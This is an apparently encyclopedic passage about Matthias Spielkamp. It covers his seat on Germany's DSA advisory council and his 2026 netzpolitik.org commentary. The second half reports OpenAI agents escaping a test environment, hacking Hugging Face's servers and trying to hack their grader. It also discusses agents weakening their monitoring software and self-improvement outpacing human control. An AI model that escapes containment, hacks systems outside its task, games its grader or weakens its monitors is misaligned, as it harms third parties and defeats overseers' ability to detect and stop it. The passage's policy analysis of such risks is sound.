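Dehmel warned against adding national rules to a law meant to be the same across the EU. She and Spielkamp disagreed about an older German rule that made large social networks name someone in Germany to receive legal papers. Dehmel said EU law left no room for it, while Spielkamp wanted to keep it and accept some legal risk. Of the two legal scholars at the hearing, Tobias Mast regretted losing the rule but thought the DSA ruled it out, and Ralf Müller-Terpitz saw some room for it in court proceedings. Dirk Freytag, who represented another digital business association, asked for at least ten months without fines because small companies still did not know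 what they had to do.

The Bundestag passed the law on 21 March 2024 and made the Bundesnetzagentur the coordinator.

### The coordinator's advisory council

The law also created an advisory council. Under the government's bill, it could advise the coordinator and commission expert opinions. At the hearing, Mast called the planned council a somewhat "toothless tiger", and Spielkamp shared the concern. Sombetzki pointed out that if an expert opinion recommended changing the agency's procedures, it was unclear whether the agency would have to respond. The council could only summon the coordinator's head to a meeting. Lina Ehrig of the federation of consumer organisations proposed requiring the agency at least to give reasons when it ignored advice.

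Three days before the final vote, the governing parties partly accommodated the critics by drafting an amendment that required publication of the council's reports and recommendations, except for business secrets and material from pending cases. Publication lets the council criticise the agency publicly but not overrule it. The internet industry association eco (2025), which has a seat on the council, still describes it as a body that issues recommendations.

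The parliamentary groups propose the members of the advisory board to Germany's Digital Services Coordinator, the Bundestag votes on them and the federal government appoints them. In July 2024 the Greens proposed Spielkamp for one of the civil society seats, according to the Bundestag's *Wahl der Mitglieder des Beirates bei der Koordinierungsstelle für Digitale Dienste* (2024). The media research institute Leibniz-HBI lists him as the representative of F5, an alliance of AlgorithmWatch and four other organisations, including Wikimedia Deutschland and Reporters Without Borders.

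The SPD parliamentary group said the coalition groups had chosen candidates for their expertise, not their party ties. Their choices still affected who counted as civil society. A separate Bundestag paper lists the conservative CDU/CSU's two nominees in that category as Markus Hartmann, a public prosecutor, and Siegfried Schneider, a former state minister.

The council first met on 18 September 2024. Bundesnetzagentur's *Teilnehmende* (2024), the attendance list, includes Spielkamp and five others who had spoken at the February hearing: Dehmel, Ehrig, Freytag, Mast and Svea Windwehr, a digital rights campaigner. Much of the argument from the hearing could therefore continue in the council. AlgorithmWatch's shareholder Christina Elmer attended as a representative of science, which gave AlgorithmWatch a tie to the council beyond its share of one civil society seat.

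Spielkamp remained a member until 2026. The Bundestag elected in February 2025 voted on council members again that October. It is unclear whether he was a candidate, what he had proposed during his term, or whether the agency changed anything as a result.

### Other posts

From 2020 to 2022 Spielkamp belonged to the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an international forum on AI policy. Its formal members were governments, so he presumably took part as one of the experts who advised them. GPAI could publish reports and recommendations but could not make rules for its member states.

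The table shows the posts outside AlgorithmWatch that its current biography of him lists.

| Type | Organisation | Spielkamp's post |
|---|---|---|
| Governing | Reporters Without Borders Germany, which defends press freedom | Governing board, since 2016 or earlier |
| Governing | Stiftung Warentest, which tests consumer products | Governing board, after an earlier advisory post |
| Advisory | Freudenberg Stiftung, a charitable foundation | Advisory council |
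| Advisory | Whistleblower Network | Advisory council, since 2016 or earlier |
| Advisory | German UNESCO Commission | Expert committee on communication and information |

His role at Stiftung Warentest has changed. An older HIIG profile lists him as a member of the foundation's advisory council, which Whistleblower-Netzwerk calls a board of trustees. This body advises on the foundation's work, while the governing board oversees its management.

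Spielkamp's two governing posts are at organisations outside government. On the DSC council and in GPAI, where he dealt with public authorities, he could only advise. This supports the objection that advisory seats give critics access without power. The access may also matter less than it seems, since AlgorithmWatch had some before the council existed. It sent the Bundesnetzagentur a request for platform data on 17 February 2024, months before the council was set up, and the agency was discussing the request with it within days.

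There is little sign that his seat on the council made Spielkamp a more cautious critic. He presented AlgorithmWatch's complaint against Google in September 2025, while he was a member. But the complaint was against a company, so it does not show how freely he would have criticised the agency he was advising.

Giving the council real power would have caused other problems. Mast suggested letting it choose or nominate the coordinator's head, to keep the post further from party politics. Müller-Terpitz thought this was probably lawful but warned that it would weaken the democratic link between voters and the office. The council's members have some mandate because politicians appoint them, but unlike members of public broadcasting councils, they do not represent particular groups in society. Trade associations also sit on the council, and a binding vote would have given them power over the authority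 that supervises their member companies. Ehrig's proposal avoids both problems because the agency would have to give reasons for rejecting the council's advice but would still make the decision itself.

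## Spielkamp's 2026 answer to warnings of AI catastrophe

In 2019 Spielkamp called ideas of artificial super-intelligence "practically irrelevant". By September 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies were warning that their own systems could get out of control. He answered them in a guest commentary for netzpolitik.org, a German news site on digital rights.

### Amodei's call for slower development

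The warnings came within about a week. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and accused the company and OpenAI, a former employer, of "gambling with our lives". According to Franzen's *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026), Evan Hubinger, one of Anthropic's lead safety researchers, then put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, followed with an essay that weekend.

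*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build the next generation. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, which Scientific American describes as the point at which AI systems can design and build their own successors with little human input. Amodei thinks it has begun across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems.

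His second reason is an intrusion at Hugging Face, a start-up whose platform developers use to share AI models and data. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing*, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and accessed Hugging Face's servers. The models were working as agents, carrying out tasks on computers by themselves. Fortunato (2026) writes in *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI* that there were around 1,200 agents and that they exchanged tens of thousands of messages.

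Amodei stresses that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the grader that scored their work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved just as badly could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

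His plan has three steps and does not ask companies to stop training models. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's. Anthropic promised to allow this whatever its competitors did. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, those governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states.

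### The commentary of 14 September

*Künstliche Intelligenz ist kein Naturereignis* ("Artificial intelligence is not a natural event"; Spielkamp, 2026) opens with Jakob van Hoddis's 1911 poem "Weltende", which makes fun of newspaper readers' fear that the world is about to end. Spielkamp sees the same thrill in current headlines about AI escaping from the laboratory and killing everyone, and admits that it is extremely hard to counter such a gripping story with what is really happening.

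He then summarises Amodei's essay and notes that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with it. In his paraphrase, these businessmen are telling the public that their products are so powerful they have trouble controlling them. Such a warning also advertises the product, but Spielkamp does not conclude that it must be false. He quotes the technology critic Brian Merchant, who asks whether such reports are hype to drive up company valuations, a real cause for concern about infrastructure, or a sign that AI companies have too much power and dangerous products, and answers "yes".

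Other critics shared the suspicion about motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was leading the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Lagozinski (2026), in *Debatte über künstliche Intelligenz*, reports that German experts doubted the companies were acting out of altruism. Amodei himself writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". These motives are a good reason not to let the companies set the terms, but they are little help in judging whether the danger exists. Amodei also admits that similar, less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic, which does little to promote the company.

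Spielkamp then treats autonomy as a matter of degree. He writes that current generative AI can act more autonomously than a pocket calculator, and that this markedly raises the risk that it causes harm, unlike with an AI weather model. He does not call AI harmless, but he objects to describing the harm as something that machines cause without people.

He relies for this on Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden. In *No, AI will not kill us all* (2026), a post on her blog Thinking in Public, Dignum argues that an agent can break into systems, gather resources or improve itself only if someone pays for the computers and electricity it needs and someone gives it access. She concludes that people or organisations must have made each of its actions possible beforehand.

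Spielkamp applies this to Hugging Face. The United States has some of the world's harshest laws against hacking, and he writes that its governments have at times misused them to threaten activists with draconian sentences. He links to the case of Aaron Swartz, whom federal prosecutors charged after he downloaded academic articles in bulk. Altman and his staff apparently did not have to fear prison for the intrusion, and Spielkamp thinks they should. He again relies on Dignum's argument that giving agents broad permissions without oversight is a governance failure. The German version in the commentary calls this a failure of *Unternehmensführung*, or company management, which is narrower than Dignum's English because "governance" could also cover the regulators who let it happen.

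His last comparison is with nuclear weapons, which he describes as a combination of warheads, delivery systems and the intelligence services that states use to watch each other. Humanity has come close to disaster several times because the intelligence failed. Nobody then argued that the weapons had got out of control and were to blame. People tried, and are still trying, to build controls that would prevent a nuclear war.

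### Responsibility and control

Dignum's premise is a sound basis for holding people responsible, since somebody at OpenAI chose the test, started the agents and paid for the computers. But it doesn't show that anyone could have contained the agents. People can be liable for something they failed to control, as a dog's owner may be when the dog slips its lead and bites a neighbour.

The intrusion also casts doubt on the claim that people grant all access. OpenAI gave its agents computing power and a test environment, but nobody gave them access to Hugging Face's servers, which they hacked. Even if OpenAI made this possible by leaving a way out, that is not the same as granting access. Dignum compares limits on agents to a speed limit of 30 km/h outside a school, which people enforce on cars built to go ten times as fast. Such a limit works if the driver can brake, but OpenAI's agents got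 past the test environment that was meant to limit them.

McKee (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, proposes a stricter test of control. Someone must be able to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse what it did, and must stand to lose something if they don't. A company can be fully responsible for a system and still have nobody who meets this test.

Detection, the first of these conditions, can fail easily. If a company gives its agents access to the software that monitors them, an agent might take a routine instruction as permission to weaken that software. Dignum could fairly reply that somebody had granted the access, but people who rely on the software to detect problems are poorly placed to do so if the agents can weaken it.

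Speed makes this harder. McKee wants companies to publish how long they take to build a system and how long to check it. Suppose a company's agents need two weeks to build each new version, while evaluators need six weeks to examine one. By the time the evaluators finish the first, three newer versions exist. A manager may still have the authority to stop the work but no longer knows what they would be stopping. This is Amodei's worry about self-improvement, and it does not require machines with a will of their own.

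McKee nevertheless agrees with much of Spielkamp's view, arguing that organisations give up control one delegation at a time. Fortunato adds that each delegation can be rational by itself, but that together they create a gap between people's formal authority and their actual control. If so, the carelessness that Spielkamp wants to punish could be hard to find in any single decision.

Dignum also makes stronger claims that the argument about responsibility does not need. She writes that there is no empirical evidence of existential risk from AI, and that reported cases of models scheming come from constructed tests and show patterns in text, not decisions. The Hugging Face intrusion also began in a test, but it reached another company's working servers. Her criticism of extinction percentages is better founded. An estimate needs a model of the process, comparable past cases and data to check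 it against, and nobody has these for human extinction. Amodei's 6 to 12 months is also a personal judgement. But a danger may still be large even if nobody can measure it. *Verlangsamte KI-Forschung nötig?* (Hagendorff, Hennig and colleagues, 2026) presents more moderate views from nine researchers in Germany and abroad whom the Science Media Center questioned. They broadly call the risks real but hard to measure, and support regulation and evaluation.

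The comparison with nuclear weapons also supports Amodei's case more than Spielkamp might like. States limited the weapons and negotiated ways to check on each other, rather than just deciding whom to blame for an accident. Amodei's evaluators and international agreements follow the same idea. Dignum's premise also supports it, because people who supply the computing power can withhold it. Amodei doesn't treat AI as a natural event either. In the sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that the risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it" and by the societies that govern it. Spielkamp's title is therefore a better answer to the headlines than to Amodei. The two mainly disagree about who should set the limits and whether anyone at the companies should be punished when those limits fail.

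### Investigations and lawsuits since the commentary

Spielkamp's call for prosecution faces a legal difficulty because hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in, as Sokhansanj (2026) explains in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* Swartz had downloaded the articles himself, but with OpenAI, a prosecutor would have to show that somebody meant the agents to enter Hugging Face's servers, or find another offence. Spielkamp describes poor oversight, which is a different kind of fault. His demand also covers Altman's employees in general, without distinguishing those who approved the test from those who only worked on it.

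Nobody had filed criminal charges by 13 October, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*. California's attorney general had opened an inquiry, and two US senators, Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, had proposed extending the federal hacking law to people who operate AI agents. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, found that experts and lawmakers disagreed over whether to use that law, consumer protection rules or new legislation.

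Two weeks after the commentary, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, quotes the group's claim that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, reports that the group wants the court to stop the agents from hacking again. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

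The plaintiffs rely on a California law in force since January 2026. As Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains, a company that developed or used an AI system may not defend itself by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This rules out the excuse that Spielkamp ridicules with his nuclear example. The complaint also relies on California's computer crime law, and the plaintiffs must still prove their allegation that OpenAI "knowingly" accessed the servers or caused the access.

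The consumer protection rules that Johnson discusses are those of the US Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies for unfair or deceptive practices. Such action is very different from a hacking charge against Altman. The agency generally keeps its investigations confidential, so Spielkamp could hardly have known whether one was under way when he wrote.

The European Commission supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Lawyers could argue about whether OpenAI's test falls under that exception, since it began in a closed environment and ended on another company's live servers. California is at least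 asking OpenAI to account for itself through its inquiry, which answers part of Spielkamp's complaint, but his harder demand that individuals face punishment has not been met.

### Compared with the article of 2018

Spielkamp wrote about automated decisions for a general political readership in "Promise and Prejudice: When Algorithms Decide", published on 27 April 2018. The Green European Journal's summary of the article is that algorithms are taking more and more decisions for us, so someone must examine the moral, social and political consequences. In 2026 he is still interested in the consequences for society and still refuses to treat the technology as simply bad. In his interview with the European AI Fund, Spielkamp said that automation could relieve people of tedious tasks and help doctors detect illness. He also said that "we are pretty much doomed" if all the value ends up with a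 few billionaires, so his distrust of the industry's owners predates Amodei's essay.

The summary, whose wording may be an editor's, describes algorithms as making the decisions. In 2026 Spielkamp attacked that way of speaking. His emphasis had changed more than his convictions, because AlgorithmWatch's founding manifesto already held the creators of such systems responsible for the results. In September 2025 AlgorithmWatch had also argued in a position paper that both those who praise AI as humanity's saviour and those who fear it as an existential threat miss the real questions of responsibility. In April 2026 it had run a story whose headline called "existential risk" the AI industry's most successful strategy.

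AlgorithmWatch's early work dealt largely with software that sorts or scores people, such as the Danish points model for families, where an official could in principle overrule the result. The agents of 2026 act on other computers by themselves, and Spielkamp accepts that this makes harm more likely. He also uses the term "artificial intelligence" in the title of his 2026 commentary, although he had rejected it in 2019 as vague and misleading. The commentary calls for prison sentences, whereas the 2018 summary called for examination.
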